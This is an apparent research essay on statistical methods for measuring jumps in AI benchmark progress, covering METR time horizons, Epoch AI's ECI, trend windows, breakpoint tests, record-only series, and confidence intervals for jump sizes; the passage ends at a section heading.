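More data on time horizons have not settled which shape is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that includes GPT-5.2, compared a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit the data equally well but gave different forecasts. The straight line, which here means exponential growth, predicted a time horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. The quadratic, which allows for faster growth, predicted it between July 2028 and March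 2032. These results are consistent with METR's rejection of a straight line in minutes, which fit much worse than any of the four. The ECI covers more models, and Epoch AI has compared eight curves on it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect time horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity. But as METR (2026) pointed out in a note on the limits of the measure, there is little data on how much faster the growth will be, and the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when advanced AI will arrive, is highly sensitive to how much faster it is.

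In that model, one number sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and a lower value gives growth that reaches infinity. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that raising this number from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

The same change would barely affect most jumps. In the earlier example, a model released six months after the previous best had eight times its time horizon, which put it 15 months ahead of a trend that doubles every seven months. If the first doubling takes seven months but each later one takes only 92% as long as the one before, the three doublings represent 19.4 months of progress and the jump is 13.4 months. The two jump sizes differ by less than two months, even though the second trend reaches infinity in a little over seven years,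 because the new result is only three doublings beyond the old one. The Great Eastern was about six times the size of any other ship, which is also less than three doublings, but that increase would have taken centuries on the exponential trend and only about a decade on the hyperbola.

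## How much does the starting date of the trend change the size of a jump?

Two analysts who agree that a trend is linear can still disagree about when it began. A longer window usually gives a steadier rate. Every score contains some random error, and the error matters less when it is spread over more years. If each score is typically off by an amount s, and the errors are independent, the rate that AI Impacts calculates from the first and last results is typically off by:

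error in the rate = s × √2 ÷ length of the window in years

Doubling the window therefore halves the error. A line of best fit also uses the results in between, so doubling the window cuts the error in its slope by a factor of about 2.8 if results arrive at a steady pace.

However, a long window may average two different rates of progress. If progress has sped up, the average is lower than the current rate and makes the next jump look too large; if progress has slowed down, the jump looks too small. A short window is more likely to reflect the current rate, but it may contain only three or four results, released within a few months of each other.

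### o1-mini, measured from four dates

OpenAI's o1-mini is a good test case because the size of its jump depends almost entirely on one decision about the window. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, it has an ECI of 136.64 and a release date of 12 September 2024. The previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, from 20 June 2024, so the record rose 6.64 points in 84 days. The table applies AI Impacts' formula with each possible starting record.

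| First record in the window | ECI | Length of window | Prior rate (points a year) | Jump size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 464 days | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 112 days | 11.4 | 0.35 years |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 72 days | 12.1 | 0.32 years |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 38 days | 11.5 | 0.35 years |

Leaving out GPT-4 cuts the jump from two years to about four months. Leaving out more records after that changes almost nothing.

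GPT-4 has this effect because it was so far ahead of other models when OpenAI released it. Two months later, the best model from any other company was Google's PaLM 2-L, which scored 114.72, more than 11 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Instant reached 121.07 in August 2023. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.32 points, 352 days after GPT-4's release. Other companies made a lot of progress before then, but none of it set a record because their models still scored below GPT-4.

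The records therefore rose by a third of a point a year over the first 352 days of the long window and by 11.4 points a year over the last 112 days. The prior rate of 3.0 points a year averages that nearly flat period with the faster rise in spring.

The same problem can arise whenever a window starts with an unusually good result. The records after it are flat for a while, so the prior rate comes out low and the next ordinary improvement looks like a jump. In an extreme case, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo gained only 1.10 points, but the formula puts it 3.2 years ahead of trend because the two records before it, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were nearly level. It seems unlikely that this was a bigger jump than o1-mini's, which was six times as many points but only 2.0 years ahead of trend on the long window.

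Later models provide a rough check on the two windows, and they clearly favour the short one, which starts with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4.5 was the first model without o1-mini's kind of step-by-step reasoning to pass o1-mini's score, among the models that Epoch AI tracks as a separate series. It came out on 27 February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini. The short window implied a gap of about four months, and the window that starts with GPT-4 implied two years. The comparison isn't clean, since companies may have used what they learned from reasoning models to improve their other models.

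The estimate from the short window is still imprecise. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130, so the uncertainty in the prior rate comes from the first record, Claude 3 Opus, whose 90% interval runs from 122.14 to 128.87. Across that interval, the prior rate falls from 25.6 to 3.7 points a year and the jump grows from 11 days to 19 months, even if o1-mini's score is exactly right.

For GPT-4, the interval runs from 120.78 to 130.06, which gives a prior rate between slightly below zero and 7.3 points a year. That range is about a third as wide, as expected with a longer window. The size of the jump is still less certain, because the formula divides by a rate that may be close to zero. The jump is at least eight months, with no upper limit.

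### When does a faster pace become the new trend?

AI Impacts has a rule of thumb for when to leave out old results. When progress seems to have sped up, its researchers generally start a new trend at the third point. They still expect progress to continue at the old rate after one unusually fast result, but after two in a row they expect the faster rate to continue.

For the ECI, the rule supports using the short window. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were both well ahead of the slow trend that began with GPT-4, so the researchers could have started a new trend by the time Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. They would then have measured o1-mini against the faster rate and found a jump of about four months.

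The rule prevents a single lucky result from setting the trend for everything after it. But it always compares the first two results of a faster period with the old, slower rate. If a field permanently speeds up, the rule can count both results as jumps even if neither was remarkable for the new period.

Land speed records show both effects. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports four jumps of more than ten years, which appear only if the analyst splits the history into several straight-line trends. Early jet-powered cars produced the first two, of 12 and 13 years. Just before them, the record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, while from 1964 to 1965 it rose at a rate of 164 miles per hour a year. A gain of 22 miles per hour would take about 12 years at the slower rate and seven weeks at the faster one.

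Here the longer window makes the jumps smaller, though it made o1-mini's jump larger. The single line includes earlier decades, when speeds rose faster than they did just before the jets, so it is steeper than a line fitted only to the slower period.

The largest of the four jumps, at 25 years, came much later, from one of the last two records in the series. At 164 miles per hour a year, 25 years of progress would add 4,100 miles per hour, so AI Impacts must have gone back to a slower trend after the rapid gains of the 1960s. Its third-point rule covers only speed-ups. For slowdowns, it says that a few slow years can make an earlier steep stretch look like noise, and leaves the researcher to decide when to switch trends. That seems reasonable, but two careful researchers could easily switch at different records and report different jumps.

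### How the window changes METR's doubling time

The time horizon has a longer history than most benchmarks, but its trend still depends heavily on the starting date. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for three windows, all ending in 2025. The last column below measures the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 against each doubling time. The two models came out two and a half months apart, and according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, or 1.26 doublings.

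| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Jump of Opus 4.6, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 5.6 months |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.9 months |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 months |

The gain is the same in every row, but the largest jump is more than four times the smallest. The gain is also very uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

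The table also shows that short windows are sensitive to measurement error. Changing the tasks cut the doubling times estimated from 2023 and from 2024 by about a fifth, but left the one from 2019 unchanged. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. In a window that starts in 2023, these models are close to the two ends, where they have the most influence on the slope. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more sensitive the short windows are, because the long trend depends heavily on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR kept its old estimates for those models.

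Moving the start of the trend from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Other sources of error matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, partly because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number doesn't affect it.

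Estimates can differ even for the same years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. METR's figure for 2024 and 2025 together, on the same older tasks, was 109 days, shorter than the estimate for either year. METR's window included several models released after August 2025, which may explain part of the difference.

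The starting date of the trend also affects forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee revisits their January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours, and the employee raised the forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about half of that, and the employee thought the forecast was much too low. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5's 5 hours, the trend since 2023 would have given about 42 hours by the end of 2026, and the trend since 2024 about 115 hours.

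Some of the trend's speed in the shorter windows may come from the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that progress is easy between time horizons of 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, so a trend that starts in 2024 crosses most of that range.

This can't explain all of it, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Both time horizons are above the easy stretch, and the doubling time between them was 113 days. Two models are not much of a trend, but 113 days is much closer to the 131-day doubling time of the trend from 2023 than to the 196 days of the trend from 2019.

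### Breakpoints chosen after seeing the data

An analyst who sees a curve bend in early 2024 and starts the trend there has chosen a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted rate of progress may change. The date may well be right, but the usual tests of whether a bend is real assume that the analyst chose the date before looking at the data.

The best-known of these is the Chow test. The analyst fits one line to the whole history and then two separate lines, one on each side of the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If E1 is the sum of squared errors around the single line, E2 is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of results, the test statistic is:

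F = ((E1 − E2) ÷ 2) ÷ (E2 ÷ (n − 4))

The 4 is the number of adjustable values in the two lines, a slope and an intercept for each. With only five results, such as the five ECI records before o1-mini, F has to be about 200 to be significant at the usual 5% level, while about 3 is enough with a long history.

The test is unreliable if the analyst tries many dates and reports the one with the largest F, because each date is another chance for random variation to look like a bend. The problem is easy to quantify with a simpler test that uses only the order of the gains.

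Suppose a benchmark has six yearly gains, and the last three are all larger than the first three. If the rate of progress never changed and every order of the gains was equally likely, this would happen 5% of the time. An analyst who had chosen to split the gains at the midpoint before seeing the data could fairly call the result significant.

Suppose the analyst looks at the gains before choosing a date, and accepts any date after which every gain is larger than every gain before it, with at least two gains on each side. Of the 720 possible orders of six gains, 104 contain such a date, so the chance of a false alarm is 14% rather than 5%. If the analyst also accepts a single gain on one side, the chance rises to 36%.

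By this test, the ECI records before o1-mini provide very little evidence of a bend. Only four gains separate them, at rates of 0.3, 10.0, 12.8 and 11.5 points a year. The smallest would come first one time in four by chance, even if the analyst had named the date in advance. The better reason to leave out GPT-4 is its unusual lead, visible in the scores of other companies' models.

Economists correct for the search with the Quandt–Andrews test. It calculates F for every candidate date, usually excluding those in the first and last 15% of the series, and compares the largest F with the largest expected by chance. For a long series with two coefficients that may change, the 5% threshold rises from about 3.0 to about 5.9. Bai and Perron developed related methods for histories with several breaks, such as the land speed records.

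The standard thresholds don't carry over directly to benchmark histories because they assume a long series and a predictor that, unlike calendar time, does not keep rising. A safer method is to simulate many histories with the real dates, a constant rate of progress and a realistic amount of noise, and run the same search for a breakpoint on each. If the best breakpoint in the real history fits no better than the best breakpoints in many of the simulated ones, there is little evidence that the rate changed. The simulation still depends on the assumed noise, which is hard to estimate from five results.

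Some analysts use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. This is better than comparing fit alone, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the usual derivation of the penalty assumes that each parameter has a true value. If the rate never changed, there is no true breakpoint, and the fitted date depends on noise in the data.

Results published after a starting date was proposed are a better test of the trend, because nobody can have chosen the date to fit them. METR suggested in March 2025 that progress might have accelerated in 2024, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the newest models in its data. The doubling time between that model and Opus 4.5 is 113 days, and METR had seen almost none of that progress when it made the suggestion. This is stronger evidence of a faster trend than any test on the earlier models could provide, but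 it is little help in dating the start of that trend.

### Letting outside knowledge fix the date

An analyst doesn't need to search for the starting date if something other than the scores fixes it. A test with one date set in advance needs no correction for trying several, which helps considerably when there are only a few results. Whatever fixes the date also gives a reason to expect the new rate to last.

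The land speed record seems a good case for this. Wheel-driven cars held it through 1963, and none has held it since 1964. An engineer could have argued beforehand that jet cars would follow a different trend, because they don't need to push against the ground through their tyres.

Even here, the starting date is not entirely clear. The first jet car to beat the old speeds, *Spirit of America*, reached 407 miles per hour in September 1963. The record was at first unofficial because the car had three wheels and its engine did not drive them. The two governing bodies agreed on a common record only in December 1964. AI Impacts also found that the first jet car in its series was not a jump and apparently was not part of the faster period, so a breakpoint at the arrival of jets would have come slightly too early.

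AI has many more events to choose from. Someone who thinks reasoning models changed the rate of progress would put the breakpoint at o1-mini, treat everything since GPT-4 as one slow trend and report a jump of two years. Someone who dates the change to the models of early 2024 would start with Claude 3 Opus and report a jump of four months. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a baseline that began in March 2024, and so left out the flat year after GPT-4.

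The main objection to choosing a start date from outside knowledge is that this knowledge may not be independent of the data. Companies release notable models so often that an analyst can find one near almost any bend in a curve, and people may remember a release as a turning point because scores rose after it. Picking the event that fits best is then another search over dates and needs the same correction. The argument for a date is much stronger if someone could have made it before the scores came in. That was possible for jet cars in 1962, but in 2023 there was no comparable reason to expect a new trend to start with Claude 3 Opus.

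## Should the trend be drawn through records only or through every submission?

A record-only series tracks the best system available at each date and can look very different from an all-submission series, which tracks the whole field. For example, Epoch AI's ECI data include 54 models released between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a record-only series leaves out all of them. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model has led the index for as long as GPT-4 did.

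The main argument for using records is that claims about jumps are usually about the best system. If someone says that AlexNet did what no earlier program could do, the right comparison is with the best earlier program. Records are also unaffected by weak entries, which can pull an average down a long way.

The main argument for keeping every result is that short histories contain little data. Six teams entered the ImageNet classification contest in 2012, and a record-only series keeps just one team's result. The other five show how much scores vary between teams using similar methods, which helps in judging whether a gain could be luck. Results that set no record also show progress between records, as in the year after GPT-4.

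### How many records would luck produce?

Records can't go down, so a record-only series can suggest progress where there is none. Suppose a field stands still, and each new result is an independent draw from the same distribution of scores. The tenth result is a record if it is the best of the first ten. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is one in ten. By the same argument, the nth result is a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as there are no ties. The expected number of records is the sum of these probabilities:

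expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

With no progress at all, we would expect a benchmark with ten results to have about three records (2.9 on average), including the first result, which is always a record.

The sum grows slowly, to 5.2 for 100 results and 7.5 for 1,000. *Extremes and Records* (2019) describes the growth as logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of results adds about 0.7 records. If a benchmark's total number of results doubles every year, there will be about 0.7 new records a year even if methods don't improve.

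Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, worked out what happens when there is real progress. In their model, each result is a random draw plus a constant, c, multiplied by its position in the series. For the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail, the answer is exact:

chance that result n is a record = (1 − e^(−c)) ÷ (1 − e^(−n × c))

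The chance of a record falls towards zero without progress, but with steady progress it levels off at 1 − e^(−c), where c is measured in units of about 0.78 standard deviations. A constant rate of records is therefore good evidence of progress in a long history with a steady flow of submissions.

In a short history, the number of records is weak evidence of progress. If the typical result improves by 0.7 standard deviations over ten results, the formula gives 3.3 expected records, compared with 2.9 if there is no progress. An improvement of 3.5 standard deviations raises the expected number to only 5.0.

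A trend also makes records harder to analyse, because one record can affect the chance that the next result is a record. This doesn't happen without a trend, or with one if the distribution is Gumbel. In simulations with several other distributions, Franke and his co-authors found that a record made another one immediately afterwards less likely. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (Wergen, Franke and Krug, 2011) reports both positive and negative correlations. An analyst therefore can't safely treat the gaps between records as independent measurements of the pace.

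Record gains can also shrink in much the same way whether a field has diminishing returns or no underlying progress. In the curve that Erdil and Sevilla fitted to machine learning benchmarks, the fourth improvement is typically a little under half the first, measured in log odds. Normally distributed results with no underlying progress give a similar pattern, with a fourth gain about half the first. The timing differs, because without progress each record takes many more attempts than the last.

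Researchers' incentives may also affect the size of gains. The forum post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a training technique that image recognition systems came to depend on. The paper that introduced it cut the record ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%, and the post suggests that the researchers stopped tuning their system once they had beaten the record. This is a guess about one paper, but if the habit is common, records understate some advances and the prior trend looks smoother than the underlying progress.

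### More entrants give better records

The number of entrants affects how good the record is as well as how often it is broken. If entries are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. So when a contest grows from 10 entrants to 100, its best score rises on average by almost one standard deviation, even if the typical entry is no better.

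The number of teams entering ImageNet grew almost that fast. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists 4 teams in 2011, 6 in 2012, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The expected best of 4 entries is 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 36 is 2.1. The effect on image classification was smaller because some of the later teams entered only other parts of the contest.

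If the number of entrants grows during the window used to estimate the prior trend, the estimated rate is too high and the next jump looks too small. Growth just before the result in question makes the jump look too large.

Luck also inflates the top score on a crowded leaderboard, since the leading model is first partly because the questions happened to suit it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and reranking all the models on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and had results for 173 models, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

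Those seven rises may still reflect real improvements, since luck had probably inflated the previous records too, so the two errors partly cancel. But a few such rises are a poor basis for estimating the pace of progress. Small gaps between models are also often inconclusive. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that in 391 of them the gap was too small to establish that the higher-ranked model was better.

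### Choosing the best of many private attempts

A developer can have the same effect on its own by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before releasing Llama 4.

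Singh's team submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the website, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer who sees two noisy scores and publishes the higher one still benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores would raise the published score by about 6 points on average.

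The two sides disagree much more about the effect of testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the versions are assumed to vary. Its own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

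LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the larger figures mix luck with real differences between versions. If a developer tests 27 versions and finds one that is truly better, the benchmark has worked as intended. The objection is fair, so only part of the gain from private testing is an error in the record.

LMArena also points out that new votes keep coming in after a model's release, so the lucky part of its score fades. That defence works for Chatbot Arena but not for a benchmark with fixed questions, where a lucky score stays in the history unless someone tests the model again.

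Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so luck raises the best score among 27 versions less than it would among 27 unrelated models. In one set of calculations, Yang and Chen found that 27 versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the versions were. Private testing can cause the same problem with a single model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening when developers try many prompts on a benchmark's questions and report the one that scores best.

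Publishing only the best of several versions distorts the measured size of a jump mainly when that practice changes between records. If every developer had always published the best of 27 versions, all the records would be too high by similar amounts, and the prior rate would hardly change. But if the earlier records came from single attempts and the new one is the best of 27, some of the apparent jump comes from the extra attempts.

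### ImageNet's other teams

The ImageNet results show how much the choice of series can matter. The table uses each team's best entry and a linear trend in raw error.

| Series | 2010 error | 2011 error | 2012 error | Jump size in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.9 years |
| Runner-up | 33.6% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 0.8 years |
| Median team | 58.3% | 33.5% | 27.05% | −0.7 years |

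The runner-up was less than a year ahead of its trend, and the median team was behind its own. Using the logarithm of the error instead changes the sizes of these gaps but not the pattern.

The median error is a poor basis for the trend here because the teams changed. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and four in 2011. Eight of the eleven did not return, and six of those had mislabelled more than half the images. The median error therefore fell by 24.8 points in a year. Among the three teams that entered both times, it fell by only 8.6 points. Extending the full median's trend would put a typical team's error at 8.7% in 2012, far below AlexNet's.

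A trend drawn only through records can also miss how fast a single team improved. The 2011 winner, a team from Xerox, had come second in 2010 and cut its error by 7.8 points, from 33.6% to 25.8%. The record fell by only 2.4 points because another team had already reached 28.2% in 2010. At Xerox's pace, AlexNet's 9.4-point gain would have taken 1.2 years, only 0.2 years more than it actually took. However, one team's improvement in one year is a weak basis for a trend, and Xerox's error rose to 27.1% in 2012.

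The other teams' results are much more useful for judging whether AlexNet was unusual. The second-best error in 2012, 26.2%, was worse than the 2011 record, so without AlexNet there would have been no new record that year. The five other teams had an average error of 28.9% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which puts AlexNet 3.7 standard deviations ahead of that average. The expected best of six normally distributed entries is only 1.3 standard deviations ahead of the mean.

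The growth from four entrants to six can't explain the gain either, because it would lower the expected best error by less than one point. Five teams are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but their results make luck an unlikely explanation for AlexNet's lead. They don't show how many years of progress that lead was worth.

### Llama models, typical models and the best models

The same choice strongly affects the jump measured for o1-mini, which raised the ECI record by 6.64 points in 0.23 years. Records since GPT-4 had been rising by 3.0 points a year.

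Meta's Llama models improved much faster over roughly the same period. LLaMA-65B scored 109.71 on 24 February 2023, and Llama 3-70B scored 122.56 on 18 April 2024. That is a gain of 12.85 points in 1.15 years, or 11.2 points a year. The two rates give very different jumps for the same result:

- at the records' rate, 6.64 ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 = 2.0 years
- at the Llama rate, 6.64 ÷ 11.2 − 0.23 = 0.36 years

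Following one product line keeps weak models from other developers out of the trend, but the size of the models in that line can change. Extending the series to Llama 3.1-70B, a July 2024 model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable values), leaves the rate at 11.2 points a year. If the analyst instead follows Meta's largest model, the series ends with Llama 3.1-405B and the rate rises to 13.7, partly because that model is about six times the size of the others.

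The larger problem is that Meta was catching up. LLaMA-65B scored 16.5 points less than GPT-4, which came out three weeks later. When Llama 3-70B came out, it was only 5.1 points below the record. Catching up with methods that others have shown to work is probably easier than raising the record, so the best systems may not have been able to improve as fast as Meta's did. Gains among Meta's largest models then slowed to 5.8 points a year between Llama 3.1-405B and Llama 4 Maverick, which came out in April 2025.

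An analyst could also use all the models released in a given period. The table below compares the second quarter of 2023 (17 models in Epoch AI's data) with the second quarter of 2024 (18 models) and shows what o1-mini's jump would be at each rate.

| Series used for the prior rate | Points a year | Jump size of o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Records, from GPT-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Best new model in the quarter | 8.1 | 0.59 years |
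| Llama, 65 to 70 billion parameters | 11.2 | 0.36 years |
| Average of the quarter's top three | 12.3 | 0.31 years |
| Upper quartile of the quarter's models | 19.5 | 0.11 years |
| Median of the quarter's models | 27.7 | 0.01 years |

At the median's rate, o1-mini was only about four days ahead of trend. The median rose so fast partly because small models made up less of the later group. Going by the sizes in their names, ten of the 17 models in 2023 had 13 billion parameters or fewer, compared with six of the 18 in 2024. But small models also improved quickly. Meta's smallest models gained 17.7 points a year from LLaMA-7B to Llama 3-8B. A developer choosing a cheap model might care about that rate, but it doesn't measure how fast the best models were improving.

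All-submission series also contain near-duplicates. Epoch AI lists three versions of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024, with scores of 128.80, 129.05 and 129.36. A line of best fit counts these as three separate results, although they are mostly evidence about one model. This gives that model too much weight and makes the trend look better supported than it is. Epoch AI also prepares a named-release series, which avoids some of this by leaving out minor variants.

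The compromises in the middle of the table each fix a different problem. A series that tracks the best new model in each period can fall, because that model may score below an older one, and GPT-4's long lead doesn't flatten the series for a year. For a contest such as ImageNet, the equivalent is each year's best result. An average of the top three depends less on any single model, but like the best score, it tends to rise when more developers take part.

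Upper quantiles, such as the 98th percentile (the score that only 2% of models exceed), largely avoid that last problem because, unlike the maximum, they don't systematically climb as more models of the same quality arrive. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the 98th percentile for this reason, and because one odd model can set the maximum. In its data, one model built on a small Llama scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

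They had thousands of models, though. With 18, the 98th percentile is close to the maximum, and a lower quantile such as the upper quartile brings back the problem of small models. For a benchmark with only a few results each year, using the top two or three from each year is probably the best compromise, if the number of serious entrants has stayed roughly the same.

Most of the jumps in the table combine a gain in the record with a rate from some other series. That is reasonable only if the record would normally rise at the other series' rate, which is doubtful when that series is the median. A more consistent method uses the same series for both the gain and the rate. The average of the top three new models rose by 6.2 points between the second and third quarters of 2024, when o1-mini came out. At that series' earlier rate of 12.3 points a year, the jump is 0.26 years, or about three months.

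## How uncertain is a jump measured from only a few earlier results?

Two earlier results are enough to calculate a rate of progress, but not to estimate how wrong that rate might be. A straight line can always be drawn through two points, so the fit doesn't show how much results normally scatter around the trend. Analysts of AlexNet had only two earlier results. A third result can fall off the line, and its distance from the line is the first evidence about scatter.

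Statisticians turn that evidence into a standard error, which is roughly how far the fitted slope would typically be from the true one. For n results and a line of best fit:

s = √(sum of squared misses ÷ (n − 2))

D = sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average

standard error of the slope = s ÷ √D

Here s is the typical scatter of a result around the line. The formula divides by n − 2 because fitting the line requires estimating two quantities from the results, its height and its slope. With only two results, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it can't estimate s.

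The 95% interval for the slope is the fitted slope plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. In a long history the multiplier is about 2. In a short one it is larger, because s comes from only a few misses and may be much too small by luck. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives these multipliers:

| Earlier results | 95% multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
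| 3 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 3.18 |
| 10 | 2.31 |

Going from three results to four cuts the multiplier by about two thirds. Going from five to ten cuts it by only about a quarter, though the extra results also reduce the standard error.

### A worked example

Suppose the best error rate on a benchmark was 30%, 28%, 27%, 24% and 23% in five successive years, and a new system reaches 14% in the sixth. A line fitted to the five earlier results falls by 1.8 points a year, and each result is within 0.6 points of it. The standard error of the slope is 0.16, so the 95% interval is −2.32 to −1.28 points a year.

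The new system gained 9 points in one year. At the earlier trend of 1.8 points per year, that gain would have taken 5.0 years, so the jump is 4.0 years after subtracting the year that passed. Using the ends of the interval for the trend instead gives jumps of 2.9 and 6.0 years. The table repeats the calculation for shorter windows.

| Results used | Slope (points a year) | 95% interval for the slope | Jump (years) | Range of the jump (years) |
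|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | −1.8 | −2.32 to −1.28 | 4.0 | 2.9 to 6.0 |
| Years 2–5 | −1.8 | −3.02 to −0.58 | 4.0 | 2.0 to 14.4 |
| Years 3–5 | −2.0 | −9.3 to +5.3 | 3.5 | about zero, with no upper limit |
| Years 4–5 | −1.0 | none | 8.0 | none |

Leaving out the first result doesn't change the slope or the jump, but it raises the jump's upper limit from 6.0 years to 14.4. With only the last three results, the interval for the slope contains zero, so the old trend might never have reached 14% and the jump has no upper limit. If the true slope was 9.3 points a year, the new system was on trend.

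The width of an interval based on three results can also change greatly when one result changes slightly. If the fourth year's error had been 25% instead of 24%, the last three results would lie exactly on a line, the standard error would be zero, and the interval's width would shrink from almost 15 points to zero. A 95% interval contains the true slope in 95% of histories if its assumptions hold, but any one interval based on three points can be far too narrow.

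### Dividing by an uncertain rate

The range of 2.9 to 6.0 years is lopsided around 4.0 because the calculation divides by the rate. A rate half a point too high changes the jump less than one half a point too low. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates doubling times in the same way, by inverting the two ends of the interval for a slope. It estimates that the number of parameters in leading AI models doubled every 8.9 months, with an interval from 7.2 to 11.6. With 40 models, this interval is only mildly lopsided, but such intervals become severely lopsided when the interval for the slope comes close to zero.

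Inverting the slope's interval also treats the last result, 23%, as an exact starting point, although the height of the trend is uncertain too. A method that the statistician Fieller published in 1940 handles both errors together. The analyst goes through every possible date and asks whether the trend line, given its uncertainty, could have been at 14% on that date. A date T stays in the interval if:

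|height of the line at T − 14| ≤ multiplier × s × √(1/n + (T − average date)² ÷ D)

The new system reached 14%, which the line fitted to all five results reaches 3.9 years later. Fieller's interval for the jump runs from 2.3 to 6.7 years, somewhat wider than the simpler range.

As Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, the interval is finite only if the denominator, here the slope, differs significantly from zero. Otherwise it may exclude only a range of values in the middle, or nothing. The last three results in the example rule out a trend at 14% only between about year 2.2 and year 4.9, when the actual errors were between 23% and 28%. They are compatible with the trend reaching 14% at any later date, or even at an earlier one, because the slope might have been positive.

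A common approximation always gives a finite range for the jump, because it treats the ratio as though it changed in a straight line with the rate. For the last three results, the range is −13 to 20 years, but the upper limit comes only from the approximation. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that can't return an infinite interval for a ratio may fall short of its claimed confidence by any amount. The usual bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, also has this weakness.

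Reporting only the jumps with finite intervals would also be a mistake. Franz points out that the reported intervals can then have an arbitrarily low chance of containing the true value. A survey of many benchmarks could easily do this by discarding the histories that give no usable range.

The problem can also arise when errors don't follow a bell curve. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) extends Fieller's method to a much larger class of distributions.

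### Was the new result ahead of the trend at all?

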